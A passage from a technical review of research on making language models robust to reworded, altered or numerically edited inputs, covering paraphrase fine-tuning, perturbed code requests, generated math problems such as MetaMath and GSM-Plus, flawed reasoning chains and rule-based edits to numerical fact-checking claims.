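A change in the answer format might explain Llama's result. In mathematics, the untrained models were prompted to reason and then answer, while the fine-tuned models were prompted to restate the question first, both in training and in the test. Restating could make the three versions of a question more alike, so that the model gives the same answer more often, whether or not that answer is right. If the restatement also loses a number or a condition, the model solves a different problem. A lost detail is likely to matter more in a calculation than in a general-knowledge question. Qwen3-4B, which was much better at mathematics from the start, may have made fewer such mistakes.

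Choi did not test the format and the training data separately. Doing so would require giving the untrained models the new instructions and fine-tuning other models on the original questions with the old instructions.

The selection of questions may also exaggerate Llama's gain in consistency. Choi chose questions that the untrained Llama had answered inconsistently, and some of that inconsistency was probably specific to that model and those instructions. Almost any change to Llama could therefore make it seem more consistent on these questions. On general knowledge, Llama's deviation did fall more than that of the other two models.

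### Altered requests for computer code

*Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* includes the comparison missing from both of these experiments, a model fine-tuned on unaltered data. The researchers started with 30,087 programming requests, each paired with a solution, and altered the requests in nine ways while keeping the solutions the same. Most of the alterations followed simple rules, such as adding typing errors, substituting synonyms or changing the tense. One used back-translation, in which a program translates the request into another language and back.

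They fine-tuned six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, counting one model at two levels of numerical precision as two. They tested the models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and counted a program as correct if it passed the problem's automatic tests. Relative loss is the drop from the unaltered score to the altered score, divided by the unaltered score.

| Fine-tuning | Unaltered requests | Altered requests | Average relative loss |
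|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1% | 6.2% | 78.2% |
| Original requests | 30.9% | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| Altered requests | 29.9% | 26.8% | 8.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning produced nearly all of the improvement on altered requests. Training on altered requests raised accuracy on them by only another 0.5 points and lowered accuracy on unaltered requests by 1.0 point. At these rates, it would give better overall accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning only if more than about two-thirds of all requests were altered.

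Relative loss, the percentage drop in score from unaltered to altered problems, makes the benefit of training on altered requests look larger. For the smallest StarCoder model, this training reduced the relative loss from 16.0% to 12.4%, even though the score on altered problems fell slightly, from 17.9% to 17.7%. The loss shrank because the score on unaltered problems fell more, from 21.3% to 20.2%.

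The averages also combine very different results from individual models. CodeLlama-7B gained 3.9 points on altered requests and lost 2.4 on unaltered ones. DeepSeek-Coder, the most accurate of the six, lost 2.8 points on altered requests and 1.5 on unaltered ones.

Of these alterations, changes to whole sentences were the closest to paraphrasing and the least useful for training. Models trained on them showed no statistically significant gain in robustness over ordinary fine-tuning, while models trained on typing errors or on a mixture of all nine alterations did.

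In another experiment, training sets with 50% to 70% of their requests altered gave the best balance. The 20% limit that Du, Wu and colleagues suggested may not apply here, because the altered requests kept their original solutions.

### Training without written paraphrases

*Same Question, Different Words* (Fu and Barez, 2025) introduces latent adversarial paraphrasing, which changes a language model's hidden states directly instead of writing paraphrases. Hidden states are long lists of numbers that the model computes from a request and updates layer by layer.

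They chose this approach after studying 100 requests with ten paraphrases each. The paraphrase that led to the worst response usually had hidden states further from those of the original request than the other paraphrases did. The correlation between this distance and the drop in quality was a modest 0.36.

Training alternates between two steps. With the model fixed, a search looks for the largest change δ to the hidden states that hardly affects how well the model predicts the recorded response:

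maximise ‖δ‖ subject to |J_δ − J₀| ≤ ε.

Here J₀ is the prediction error on the recorded response without the change δ, J_δ is the error with it, ‖δ‖ is the size of δ, and ε is a small allowance. A penalty grows whenever the error moves outside the allowance, which pulls the search back. In the other step, δ stays fixed and the model learns to produce the recorded response despite it. Fu and Barez mix this with ordinary fine-tuning.

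The limit on prediction error is a proxy for checking meaning, based on the assumption that a faithful paraphrase leaves the response about as easy to predict as before. But a change that passes this test may not correspond to any request a person could write, and people can't check whether it does by reading it.

Fu and Barez compared their method with ordinary fine-tuning and with fine-tuning that included 10,000 paraphrases from a commercial language model. GPT-4o-mini judged each response against one from GPT-4. The table gives the win rate, which measures how strongly the judge preferred the fine-tuned model's response. "Worst" is the win rate on the least successful paraphrase of each request.

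| Training | Llama-3-8B, original | Llama-3-8B, worst | Mistral-7B, original | Mistral-7B, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.1% | 1.4% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| With written paraphrases | 11.5% | 1.8% | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Latent adversarial paraphrasing | 12.6% | 2.0% | 11.1% | 1.6% |

Both methods lowered Llama's score on the original requests and raised Mistral's. Their worst-case gains were too small to confirm with a test of 100 requests. In another experiment with the same Llama model, latent adversarial paraphrasing scored 10.2% on the original requests and 5.0% in the worst case, so the results vary considerably. Average scores on six general benchmarks changed by less than a point.

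Other methods keep the different wordings but train the model to give the same answer to all of them. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) puts each question into several prompt formats. If more than half lead to the same answer, that answer becomes the pseudo-label for all of them. Otherwise, the question does not contribute to training. Agreement between formats rose by 11.6% on average across 11 datasets, and F1 rose by 8.9%.

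Training a model to answer paraphrased questions consistently can improve its accuracy if the answer it repeats is correct. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) tests this on a system that looks up documents before answering. Rewarding the system only for giving similar answers to paraphrases raised its exact-match score on TriviaQA from 42.0% to 51.5%. The proposed explanation is that a model is unlikely to invent the same false answer under different wordings. It may still repeat a wrong answer that reflects a widespread misconception.

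Penalizing a model for responding differently to paraphrases may add little if it already trains on paraphrases with correct labels. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a robot-control model that predicted its actions with an error of 0.0002 when given the exact training instruction and 2.68 when given a paraphrase. The researchers then compared training on paraphrased instructions with and without a penalty for inconsistency. With the penalty, the success rate rose 2.8 points on original instructions and fell 2.0 points on paraphrased ones, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

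### Could the scoring be at fault?

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the apparent sensitivity to wording comes from how researchers score answers. One common method compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options, rather than checking the answer it writes, and those probabilities can shift when the instructions request a different format. Exact-match and F1 scores can also penalise a correct answer that is worded differently from the recorded one. For example, "fifty years" gets an F1 of only 0.5 if the recorded answer is "50 years".

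One study tested seven models with 12 sets of instructions per benchmark. For Gemma-2 on a collection of school science questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across the instructions was 0.28 when answers were scored by comparing probabilities, and 0.005 when another language model judged the written answers. In mathematics, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's.

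This is strong evidence against some scoring methods but weaker evidence about paraphrased questions, because Hua and colleagues changed the instructions and option labels but not the questions. For one set of factual questions, they only added an opening sentence, such as a request to think carefully.

Individual answers can also change while the average stays stable. In a check by human annotators, 27% of questions were answered correctly under some of the 12 sets of instructions and incorrectly under others. On GPQA, a collection of difficult science questions, the share was 48%. Hua and colleagues treat this as minimal variation, but a user who asks one of those questions may get a right or a wrong answer depending on the instructions.

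The objection applies most directly to the results of Hejabi and colleagues, who compared probabilities. It could also affect the PopQA results of Yu and colleagues and the TriviaQA gain, since both were scored by exact matching. Fine-tuning on short recorded answers may raise such scores simply by teaching the model to answer in the expected form. Choi read the chosen option from a fixed place in the response, so training may have raised accuracy by reducing formatting mistakes. Fewer formatting mistakes would not explain why Llama's accuracy in mathematics fell.

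Other results are less vulnerable to this scoring problem. The programming study scored code by running it, and Faghih and colleagues graded written answers and treated equivalent numbers as equal. Yu and colleagues used a language model to judge the SimpleQuestions answers, including those behind the GPT-5 figures.

Judges make mistakes too. According to *JudgeSense* (2026), a judge can agree well with people on average and still change individual verdicts when its instructions are reworded. It may even give different verdicts on an identical prompt. These errors add up when a single failure in several attempts counts against a model. If a judge wrongly rejected 2% of correct answers at random, it would record at least one false failure for nearly 10% of the questions a model answered correctly all five times. GPT-5's failure rate of 26.0% over five rewordings is therefore less certain than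 its rate of 9.9% after one.

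## Generated arithmetic and word problems

Changing a number in a word problem usually changes the answer, whereas rewording a question should not. In *GSM-PLUS*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2024) altered school problems to test whether models could still solve them. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18 a day.

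If Janet's ducks lay 20 eggs instead, she earns (20 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $26. A developer who changes the question but keeps the old answer produces a bad training example that pairs 20 eggs with $18. Alongside the original, it teaches a model that the number of eggs doesn't affect Janet's earnings, which encourages the obstinate mistakes described earlier. Copying the worked solution as well would add a second fault, because it starts from 16 eggs, which is no longer in the question.

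### Templates and formulas

A program can calculate the new answer if it stores Janet's problem as a template with blanks for the numbers, along with the formula (eggs − eaten − baked) × price. It also needs limits on the numbers, since five eggs would leave Janet with −2 to sell.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) is a benchmark made from such templates. *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one about a cook who peels shrimps and then sautés them in batches. If the cook peels 6 shrimps a minute and sautés 30 per ten-minute batch, 90 shrimps take 90/6 + (90/30) × 10 = 45 minutes. The template allows only totals that are divisible by both the peeling rate and the batch size. With 100 shrimps, the formula would use three and a third batches, but the cook would need four.

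A program that only fills in blanks can't detect when new numbers make a sentence ambiguous, so even a correct formula can give a wrong label. One version of Janet's problem replaces "three" with 1/4 and $2 with $2.50. If she eats a quarter of an egg, she earns $29.375. But a reader could easily take "she eats 1/4 for breakfast" to mean a quarter of the eggs, which gives $20.

### Training on plain sums

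In *Integrating Arithmetic Learning Improves Mathematical Reasoning in Smaller Models*, Gangwar, Bhat and Kani generated about 1.3 million arithmetic problems with no story to misread, such as "Find the value of 3 + 1872" and "Calculate 1% of 3200". Each has two operands of up to seven digits. The researchers sampled the operands uniformly on a logarithmic scale so that each length would be about equally common. If they had sampled uniformly from the whole numbers below ten million, 90% would have had seven digits.

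The training on generated arithmetic was meant to help small models, which often set up a word problem correctly and then miscalculate. One model wrote 6 + 38 = 42 in a problem about adding up sausages, but got the correct answer, 44, after the arithmetic training.

In the first experiment, models trained on the sums for two passes and then on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems that take two to eight steps. The GSM8K training data was either 6,961 original examples or about 175,000 solutions that Mistral-7B had written for the same problems. The table gives accuracy on unaltered GSM8K test problems for models trained without and with the sums.

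| Model | Small word-problem set | Large word-problem set |
|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-Base | 7.7% → 10.5% | 17.5% → 21.4% |
| FlanT5-Large | 12.9% → 17.1% | 22.4% → 27.7% |
| GPT2 | 5.5% → 6.6% | 14.8% → 19.6% |
| GPT2-Medium | 7.9% → 7.4% | 21.4% → 25.9% |
| GPT2-Large | 8.5% → 7.1% | 19.9% → 24.3% |

The two larger GPT-2 models lost accuracy with the small set. A program calculated the answers to the sums, so label noise can't explain these losses. Gangwar and colleagues suggest that the sums specialised the models in arithmetic, which made it harder for them to adapt to word problems afterwards. The large set gave them enough practice to readjust.

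Another test supports this explanation. The researchers gave each model a correct solution up to the point of a calculation and checked the next number it produced. The GPT-2 models made fewer errors here after training on sums, even with the small set, so their losses must have come from other parts of the task. More than two passes over the sums did not help further and sometimes lowered accuracy on word problems.

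The losses are small. GPT2-Large's 1.4-point loss is about 18 of 1,319 test problems, and it shrank to 0.3 points when the researchers sampled eight answers and took the most common one. But GPT2-Medium's loss grew from 0.5 to 1.3 points under the same procedure.

### Do the sums make a model more robust?

In the second experiment, the researchers added the sums to Tülu 3, a general training mixture of nearly a million examples, and trained GPT2-Large on the combined data. They tested the model on 100 GSM8K problems and on 50 versions of each with different numbers, made from the GSM-Symbolic templates.

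| Scoring | Training | Original numbers | Changed numbers | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common of eight answers | Without sums | 15.3% | 8.5% | 6.8 | 44.4% |
| Most common of eight answers | With sums | 22.0% | 16.3% | 5.7 | 25.9% |
| Single answer | Without sums | 10.0% | 6.8% | 3.2 | 32.0% |
| Single answer | With sums | 17.0% | 13.3% | 3.7 | 21.8% |

The researchers cite relative drops in accuracy of 44.4% and 25.9% as evidence of greater robustness. In percentage points, the drop narrowed only from 6.8 to 5.7, and with single answers it widened slightly. Robust accuracy nearly doubled, but mainly because the model got better at these problems in general.

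The sums added about a tenth as much text as the general mixture contained, so the researchers also tried removing 10% of the mixture to compensate. Accuracy on GSM8K was then 12.6%, compared with 15.0% for the full mixture without sums and 16.3% with them. On GSM-Plus, the benchmark of altered problems that Li and colleagues built, it was 7.4%, compared with 7.0% and 9.2% respectively. Replacing general examples with sums therefore lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on GSM8K and raised it by 0.4 points on GSM-Plus. If these were the only two kinds of problem, the replacement would raise overall accuracy only if altered problems made up more than 86% of the total.

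Adding the sums lowered GPT-2's average score on BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, from 19.0% to 18.0%, even when nothing was removed. GPT-2, released in 2019, has little spare capacity, so a larger model's score might fall less.

Mondorf and colleagues trained a stronger model, Llama-3.1-8B, on complete word problems from the GSM-Symbolic templates, with solutions filled in by formula. They first searched for hard versions of the problems by changing one blank at a time. The search favoured versions where the model's hidden states while answering were far from its hidden states when it answered the same template correctly. These versions lowered accuracy much more than random ones. Compared with the original problems, the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model dropped by 9.0% on the versions found by the search and 2.2% on random ones.

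They then took versions that Llama had got wrong, sorted them into three levels of difficulty and trained a separate copy on each level. On versions of templates left out of training, accuracy rose from 69.3% to 72.9% after training on the easiest level, 81.1% after the middle level and 83.0% after the hardest. But on the easiest third of the test problems that Llama had originally failed, the copy trained on the hardest versions scored 73.7%, while the copy trained on the easiest scored 78.2%. All these scores come from altered problems, so they don't show how training affected accuracy on the original problems.

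### MetaMath's rewritten problems

A language model can vary the wording and structure of a problem as well as its numbers. In *MetaMath*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5-Turbo to expand the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, a collection of harder competition problems, into 395,000 examples. About 155,000 were new solutions to the original problems, 130,000 rephrased problems and 110,000 backward problems.

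A backward problem hides one number from the original problem and supplies the original answer. In one original problem, James buys 5 packs of beef weighing 4 pounds each, at $5.50 a pound, and pays $110. The backward version says he buys x packs and pays $110, and asks for x. The answer changes from 110 to 5, but the developer already knows it because it is the hidden number.

Asking a model to reverse a problem freely is much less reliable. GPT-4 drafted the GSM-Plus problems, and people then checked them. Only 29.8% of its reversed problems passed, compared with 91.5% of those with substituted numbers and 97.5% of the rewordings.

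The researchers checked the MetaMath examples by having GPT-3.5-Turbo solve each problem step by step and keeping only solutions whose final answer matched the known one. Like the round-trip check used in reading comprehension, this can reject good examples that the model fails to answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo solved 80.7% of the original training problems and 76.3% of the rephrased ones. The similar figures suggest that most rephrasings kept the meaning, but a single attempt would reject about a fifth of good problems, probably the harder ones.

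LLaMA-2-7B scored 41.6% on unaltered GSM8K problems after training on the original examples, 59.7% with rephrased problems, 64.4% with all the kinds of example made from GSM8K, and 66.5% with the full dataset. By contrast, Choi's training on paraphrased questions lowered Llama's accuracy in mathematics, though it also changed the answer format.

Accuracy fell when the researchers added about 47,000 solutions from an earlier dataset, which also contained only solutions with correct final answers. Yu, Jiang and colleagues attribute much of MetaMath's success to variety. Expanding a set of 80,000 examples with 20,000 more solutions to the same questions raised accuracy by only 0.1 points, while expanding it with 20,000 backward problems raised accuracy by 2.3 or 2.6 points, depending on the problems' form.

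### MetaMath on altered problems

GSM-Plus contains eight altered versions of each of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems. Some have different numbers or wording, while others add a step, reverse the problem, insert an irrelevant fact or remove a necessary one. Li and colleagues tested MetaMath models and their base models, and gave the base models eight worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM-Plus | Drop in points | Relative drop |
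|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 13.4% | 8.1% | 5.3 | 39.5% |
| MetaMath, LLaMA-2-7B | 66.7% | 44.4% | 22.4 | 33.5% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 56.7% | 40.0% | 16.7 | 29.4% |
| MetaMath, LLaMA-2-70B | 82.1% | 59.4% | 22.7 | 27.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 26.2% | 13.4 | 33.9% |
| MetaMath, Mistral-7B | 77.8% | 56.3% | 21.5 | 27.7% |

MetaMath training greatly increased the number of altered problems that each model solved. The drop in accuracy from original to altered problems shrank in relative terms but grew in points, more than fourfold for the smaller LLaMA model. The drop in points grew because the models solved few of the original problems before this training, and so had few correct answers to lose.

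Part of the remaining drop comes from problems with a missing fact, where the right response is to say that there is no answer. Most of the openly available models failed nearly all of these. MetaMath's examples all have definite answers, so its models were not trained to decline. Without these problems, the relative drop for the smaller LLaMA version is 26.7%.

The comparison doesn't include a LLaMA-2 model trained only on the original GSM8K problems, so it can't separate the benefit of generated examples from that of ordinary fine-tuning. The same 7-billion-parameter model had relative drops of 35.4% to 39.2% when trained on other generated or partly generated datasets, which suggests that the choice of examples matters.

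*FLAMES* (Seegmiller, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) compared ten ways of writing new problems, using the same generator, solver and student model for each. The comparison left out GSM-Plus problems with missing facts. Training on rephrased problems gave 81.2% accuracy on GSM8K and 69.7% on GSM-Plus, and one of MetaMath's two kinds of backward problem gave 80.5% and 69.6%. A method that suggests ways to make a problem harder and then edits the problem to match gave 85.3% and 75.9%. This method had higher accuracy than the backward method on both the unaltered GSM8K problems and the altered GSM-Plus problems, although the researchers had classed the backward method as a way to improve robustness.

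### Right answers from faulty solutions

Checking the final answer doesn't verify the steps that led to it. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a problem about choosing four courses from English, Algebra, Geometry, History, Art and Latin. The four must include English and at least one mathematics course.

The correct count is 9. If the student takes both Algebra and Geometry, there are 3 choices for the remaining course. If the student takes only one of them, there are 3 ways to choose two of the other three courses, which gives 3 combinations with Algebra and 3 with Geometry.

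The generated solution also gave 3 choices with both mathematics courses. It then counted "Algebra and another math course" and "Geometry and another math course" as separate cases with 3 choices each, although these are the same three programmes. It therefore counted three programmes three times and left out the other six, but passed the check because 3 + 3 + 3 is still 9.

Adding one course, such as Music, to the list changes the correct total to 4 + 6 + 6 = 16, but the faulty method gives 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. A model that learns the faulty method can get the original problem right but fail when a number changes, which robustness training should prevent.

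Solutions that reach the right answer despite a faulty step are more common for harder problems. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts examined solutions written by twelve openly available models. Among those with the right final answer, 3.5% contained a faulty step on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level math problems. The experts had reference solutions, and the researchers dropped about 30% of all cases because the experts couldn't agree. *Step-KTO* (2025), which used a language model to look for errors, reports a rate of 27.3% for an 8-billion-parameter model on MATH problems. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), most of the flawed solutions contained logical fallacies or guesses.

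### Varying the share of faulty solutions

Chandra and colleagues measured how faulty solutions in the training data affect accuracy on unaltered problems. They had Gemma-2-27B write deliberately flawed solutions to MATH training problems, with invented formulas and wrong final answers, and mixed these in known proportions with solutions that reached the right answer. They then trained the much smaller Gemma-2-2B on each mixture and tested it on 500 unaltered problems.

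| Share of deliberately flawed solutions | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

The majority learner described earlier would have lost nothing until about half the solutions were wrong, but this model had already lost 5 points when 25% were wrong. When trained only on flawed solutions, it scored below the 12% it had achieved before training. These figures are the best scores from each training run, so they may be slightly high.

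Ordinary mistakes did much less harm than deliberate ones. When all the training solutions came from Gemma's unprompted failures, accuracy was 19%, compared with 17% after training on correct human-written solutions. On GSM8K, training on solutions with wrong answers gave slightly higher accuracy than training on solutions with right answers (40% against 38%), though there were only 594 training examples of each kind.

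Chandra and colleagues give two reasons: many failed solutions are mostly right, and text from a related model is easier for the student model to learn from than human writing. To test the second reason, they had Gemma paraphrase the human solutions without changing the mathematics, and accuracy on MATH rose from 17% to 20%. Correctness mattered more in Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Gemma-2-2B scored 36% on Countdown after training on right answers and 16% after training on wrong ones.

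MetaMath includes a similar experiment with LLaMA-2-7B and three training sets of 7,473 solutions each. Accuracy on GSM8K was 41.6% with the original solutions, 43.6% with generated solutions that had wrong answers and 52.2% with generated solutions that had right ones. One of the wrong solutions was for a problem about how many 4-ounce hamburgers someone must eat to beat last year's contest winner, who ate 84 ounces. The solution divided 84 by 4, which is still a useful step to learn, but gave the answer as 21 instead of 22.

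Adding failed solutions to the training set, rather than substituting them for successful ones, has had mixed results. *Synthesis by Design* (2025) expanded 39,000 successful examples to 100,000 by including failures. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 71.3% to 70.5% on GSM8K but rose from 19.7% to 22.7% on MATH. The larger training set may account for some of the gain. *AceMath* (2024) reports lower results both after adding 500,000 low-quality examples to a million better ones and after removing all the synthetic examples.

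Strict filtering for errors can lower a model's accuracy by removing too many training problems. Seegmiller and colleagues generated 150,000 problems and three solutions to each. All three solutions agreed on 45,000 of the problems, and a model trained on only those scored 82.9% on GSM8K and 56.4% on MATH. A model trained on every problem with its first solution scored 84.8% and 61.1%. When both sets were limited to 45,000 problems, the average scores differed by only 0.1 points, so the advantage of the unfiltered set came from its size.

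Their best average came from keeping every problem and choosing a solution that agreed with at least one other, or the first solution if none agreed. As with the relabelled reading-comprehension questions, this improves the answers without discarding the difficult questions. Developers can also correct the examples. *MathDebugger* (2025), a benchmark of sound and faulty synthetic problems, reports that models correct an example more accurately when the type of error is known.

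## Altered numbers in fact-checking

Changing a number in a true claim usually makes it false, so a developer can label the new claim without the recalculation that an altered word problem requires. Aarnes and Setty used this to train language models that judge numerical claims against evidence. One claim states that US unemployment "fell to 3.5% in February 2020", and the evidence gives the same figure. When they changed "3.5%" to "six percent" in the claim, a model without fine-tuning still called it true.

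The claims come from *QuanTemp* (V, Anand and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 15,514 numerical claims that professional fact-checkers had rated. Aarnes and Setty reduced the ratings to true and false, and their test set has 264 true claims and 615 false ones. The evidence for each claim is the fact-checkers' written justification for their rating, without the verdict summary.

### Six ways to edit a number

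The table shows the six edits applied to the unemployment figure. Three of them have one version that preserves the label and one that changes it, and the other three always produce a claim labelled false.

| Edit | Labelled true | Labelled false |
|---|---|---|
| Numeration (digits to words) | "three point five percent" | "six percent" |
| Approximation | "about 3.5%" | "about 5%" |
| Range | "between 3.15% and 3.85%" | "between 5% and 6%" |
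| Random number | none | "8.1%" |
| Negation | none | "-3.5%" |
| Masking | none | "####" |

Scripts made these edits, not a language model. The rules come from an earlier study, *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025). A tagging program finds the numbers in a claim, and a script changes them. For a label-changing approximation, the script multiplies the number by 0.5, 0.6, 1.4 or 1.5, rounds the result and adds "about". For a label-changing numeration, it raises the number by 10% and writes it in words. Under that rule, 3.5% would become "three point eight five percent", which is much closer to the true figure than the "six percent" in the published example.

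The label follows from the fact-checkers' rating and the kind of edit, so no model has to judge the new claim. A model would mislabel the same kinds of claims that the training is meant to help it judge. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B, the main model in the study, gave the right verdict on only 62.8% of true claims that an edit had made false. If a developer had used it to label these claims, it would have wrongly marked 37% of them as true.

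Rule-based labels can still be wrong when the rule doesn't account for the words around the number. One of the study's examples changes "over 30 million filed" to "over 10–15 million filed" and labels the result false, although anything over 30 million is also over 15 million. Editing a false claim can also make it true. For example, if a claim is false because it gives 50 deaths instead of 55, raising the number by 10% corrects it, but the script still labels it false. Aarnes and Setty checked the edited claims by hand in the earlier study, but they don't mention a similar check of the 22,180 altered claims in the new training data. These errors are easy to trace, and a developer could remove many of them by skipping claims that contain "over" or "more than".

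### Why ordinary fine-tuning made the model less robust

Aarnes and Setty fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on unaltered claims alone, on equal numbers of unaltered and altered claims, and on altered claims alone. Each score in the table is the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Test claims | No fine-tuning | Unaltered only | Unaltered and altered | Altered only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, unaltered | 86.4 | 95.8 | 93.2 | 94.7 |
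| False, unaltered | 94.3 | 96.8 | 97.4 | 95.5 |
| True, still true after the edit | 84.9 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 94.5 |
| True, made false by the edit | 62.8 | 8.7 | 97.7 | 98.7 |
| False, still false after the edit | 94.8 | 97.1 | 98.1 | 96.8 |

Fine-tuning on unaltered claims improved every score except the one for label-changing edits, which fell from 62.8% to 8.7%. The trained model's verdicts seemed to depend little on the number in the claim. If they had not depended on it at all, each edited claim would have received the same verdict as the original. The model called 95.8% of the unaltered true claims true, so it would have scored 4.2% on edits that made those claims false and 95.8% on label-preserving edits. Its actual scores were 8.7% and 95.8%.

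Aarnes and Setty blame the shortcut described earlier, in which a model confirms any claim that resembles the evidence. The evidence may make this worse. In the unaltered data, each fact-checker's text normally accompanies one claim with one label, so a model can learn to predict the label from the text's tone without comparing any figures. Tone no longer predicts the label in the altered data, because the same text appears with both a true and a false version of the claim.

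Older fact-checking models relied on evidence in this way. Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021), in *Automatic Fake News Detection*, trained models on claims from two fact-checking websites, with search results as evidence. On claims from PolitiFact, their best model scored an F1 of 0.36 with only the evidence and 0.29 with the claim added. Aarnes and Setty did not train a model on evidence alone, so it is unknown how much this reliance explains their result.

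A fact-checking model may also rely on what it remembers from earlier training. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) repeatedly removed the sentences a model had cited and found that models often kept their verdict. They point out that ordinary fine-tuning never penalises this, because the evidence is always present. But memory alone seems a poor explanation for the 8.7%, since a model that remembered the unemployment rate should reject "six percent".

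Training on all six edits raised the score to 97.7%. The smallest model in the study, with 0.6 billion parameters, reached 88.4% after the same training, compared with 74.0% for GPT-5.4 Pro without fine-tuning. This training made small adjustments to the models' internal weights. When Aarnes and Setty instead left Qwen3-8B's weights fixed and trained only 20 vectors placed before the input, the model scored 35.8%, well below the untrained model.

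### The effect on unaltered claims

Adding the altered examples lowered accuracy on unaltered true claims from 95.8% to 93.2% (from 253 to 246 of 264 claims), a small difference for a single training run. On unaltered false claims, the number judged correctly rose slightly, from 595 to 599 of 615. Overall accuracy on unaltered claims barely changed, from 848 of 879 correct after ordinary fine-tuning to 845 after training on the mixture.

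Training on the altered examples made the model somewhat more likely to call a claim false. The effect is clearer for label-preserving edits, where the model accepted 498 of 545 true claims, down from 522. One possible reason is that only about 10% of the available altered training claims are true, because three of the six edits produce only false claims and all six leave false claims false.

Examples in a prompt can cause a similar shift without training. In the earlier study, Aarnes and Setty showed Qwen3-32B one false claim for each type of edit. Its accuracy rose from 16.4% to 67.6% on masked claims but fell from 84.4% to 79.3% on unaltered true claims.

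Aarnes and Setty attribute the drop on label-preserving edits to the unaltered training examples, not the altered ones. They cite the results of the model trained only on altered claims, which did better than the model trained on the mixture for all three groups of originally true claims. The model trained only on altered claims still learned from mostly real text, because each altered claim is a real claim with only its number changed, paired with a real fact-checker's text.

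This model was worse on unaltered false claims, though. It judged 587 of the 615 correctly, which brings its total to 837 of 879, eight fewer than the mixture. Part of its advantage on true claims therefore came from accepting more claims in general. That can't explain all of it, because the model also rejected slightly more of the claims that an edit had made false.

Other runs also weaken the explanation. The model trained only on unaltered claims had the highest label-preserving score in the table, so these claims do no harm by themselves. When Aarnes and Setty kept the unaltered claims but left out one type of edit, the label-preserving score often rose just as much, from 91.4% to 94.1% without masking, 94.5% without numeration and 96.5% without random numbers. The overall balance of the training mixture seems a more likely cause than the unaltered claims. Checking this would require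 the number of true and false examples in each run, which Aarnes and Setty don't report.

### Leaving out one type of edit

The next table compares the model trained on all six edits with models that were each trained on five. Each pair of scores is for the edit left out.

| Edit left out | Number changed, claim now false | Number preserved, claim still true |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 100.0% → 13.4% | none |
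| Numeration | 96.3% → 62.0% | 91.2% → 93.1% |
| Negation | 98.1% → 67.3% | none |
| Random number | 99.5% → 94.0% | none |
| Range | 95.8% → 95.3% | 93.2% → 65.8% |
| Approximation | 95.7% → 97.8% | 89.2% → 54.0% |

Models rejected masked numbers only when their training included them. Without numeration in training, accuracy on written-out wrong numbers fell below the untrained model's 69.6%, perhaps because the model had not been trained to match words to digits.

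Only the label-changing approximations are redundant, although Aarnes and Setty describe both kinds that way. When trained without either kind, the model still rejected wrong numbers that followed "about", but it also rejected nearly half of the correct ones. It needed the label-preserving examples to learn that "about 50 years" can be a fair description of 50 years.

Training on a single type of edit left similar gaps. The model trained only on random numbers caught 80.6% of all label-changing edits, the best result for a single type. But it accepted only 18.4% of true claims in which a correct range replaced the exact figure, apparently because it had learned to reject unfamiliar numbers.

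Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found that training on one kind of label-changing edit can be worse than no augmentation. Their models decided whether one sentence follows from another. A model trained on edits that inserted words scored 67.8% on edits that replaced words, while a model trained on the same amount of unaltered data scored 75.2%. They attribute this to the model concentrating on the feature that the edits change and neglecting others that also determine the answer. In the numerical study, by contrast, a model trained on a single type of edit never scored lower on any label-changing edit than a model trained only on unaltered claims, though that baseline was already very low.

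### Is a claim with a masked number false?

"The unemployment rate fell to ####" is missing a figure that evidence could contradict, so a careful fact-checker would probably decline to rate it. But the models could answer only true or false, and the scoring rule counted "false" as correct.

Models without fine-tuning often treat the symbols as a blank to fill in. In the earlier study, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged a claim that a state had spent "more than $#########" on vehicles. It found a figure of $11 million in the evidence and labeled the claim true. When the prompt included examples of false claims, it described the same claim as "inherently un-verifiable" and labeled it false. The description was reasonable, but none of the available labels matched it.

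Masked claims make up 216 of the 1,029 label-changing test items, so the rule strongly affects the averages. Without them, the untrained Qwen3-8B would score about 77% instead of 62.8%, GPT-5.4 Pro about 87% instead of 74.0%, and the model trained on all six edits 97.0%. The trained model's lead over GPT-5.4 Pro would shrink from 24 points to about 10. Ordinary fine-tuning would still look just as harmful, scoring about 9.5%.

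A developer could avoid the problem by giving masked claims a third label, "not enough information". Deng and colleagues train models on each claim twice, once with its evidence and once with the supporting sentences removed, and use this label for the second version. They also have three language models search for supporting sentences that the annotators missed, because leaving one in would make the label wrong.

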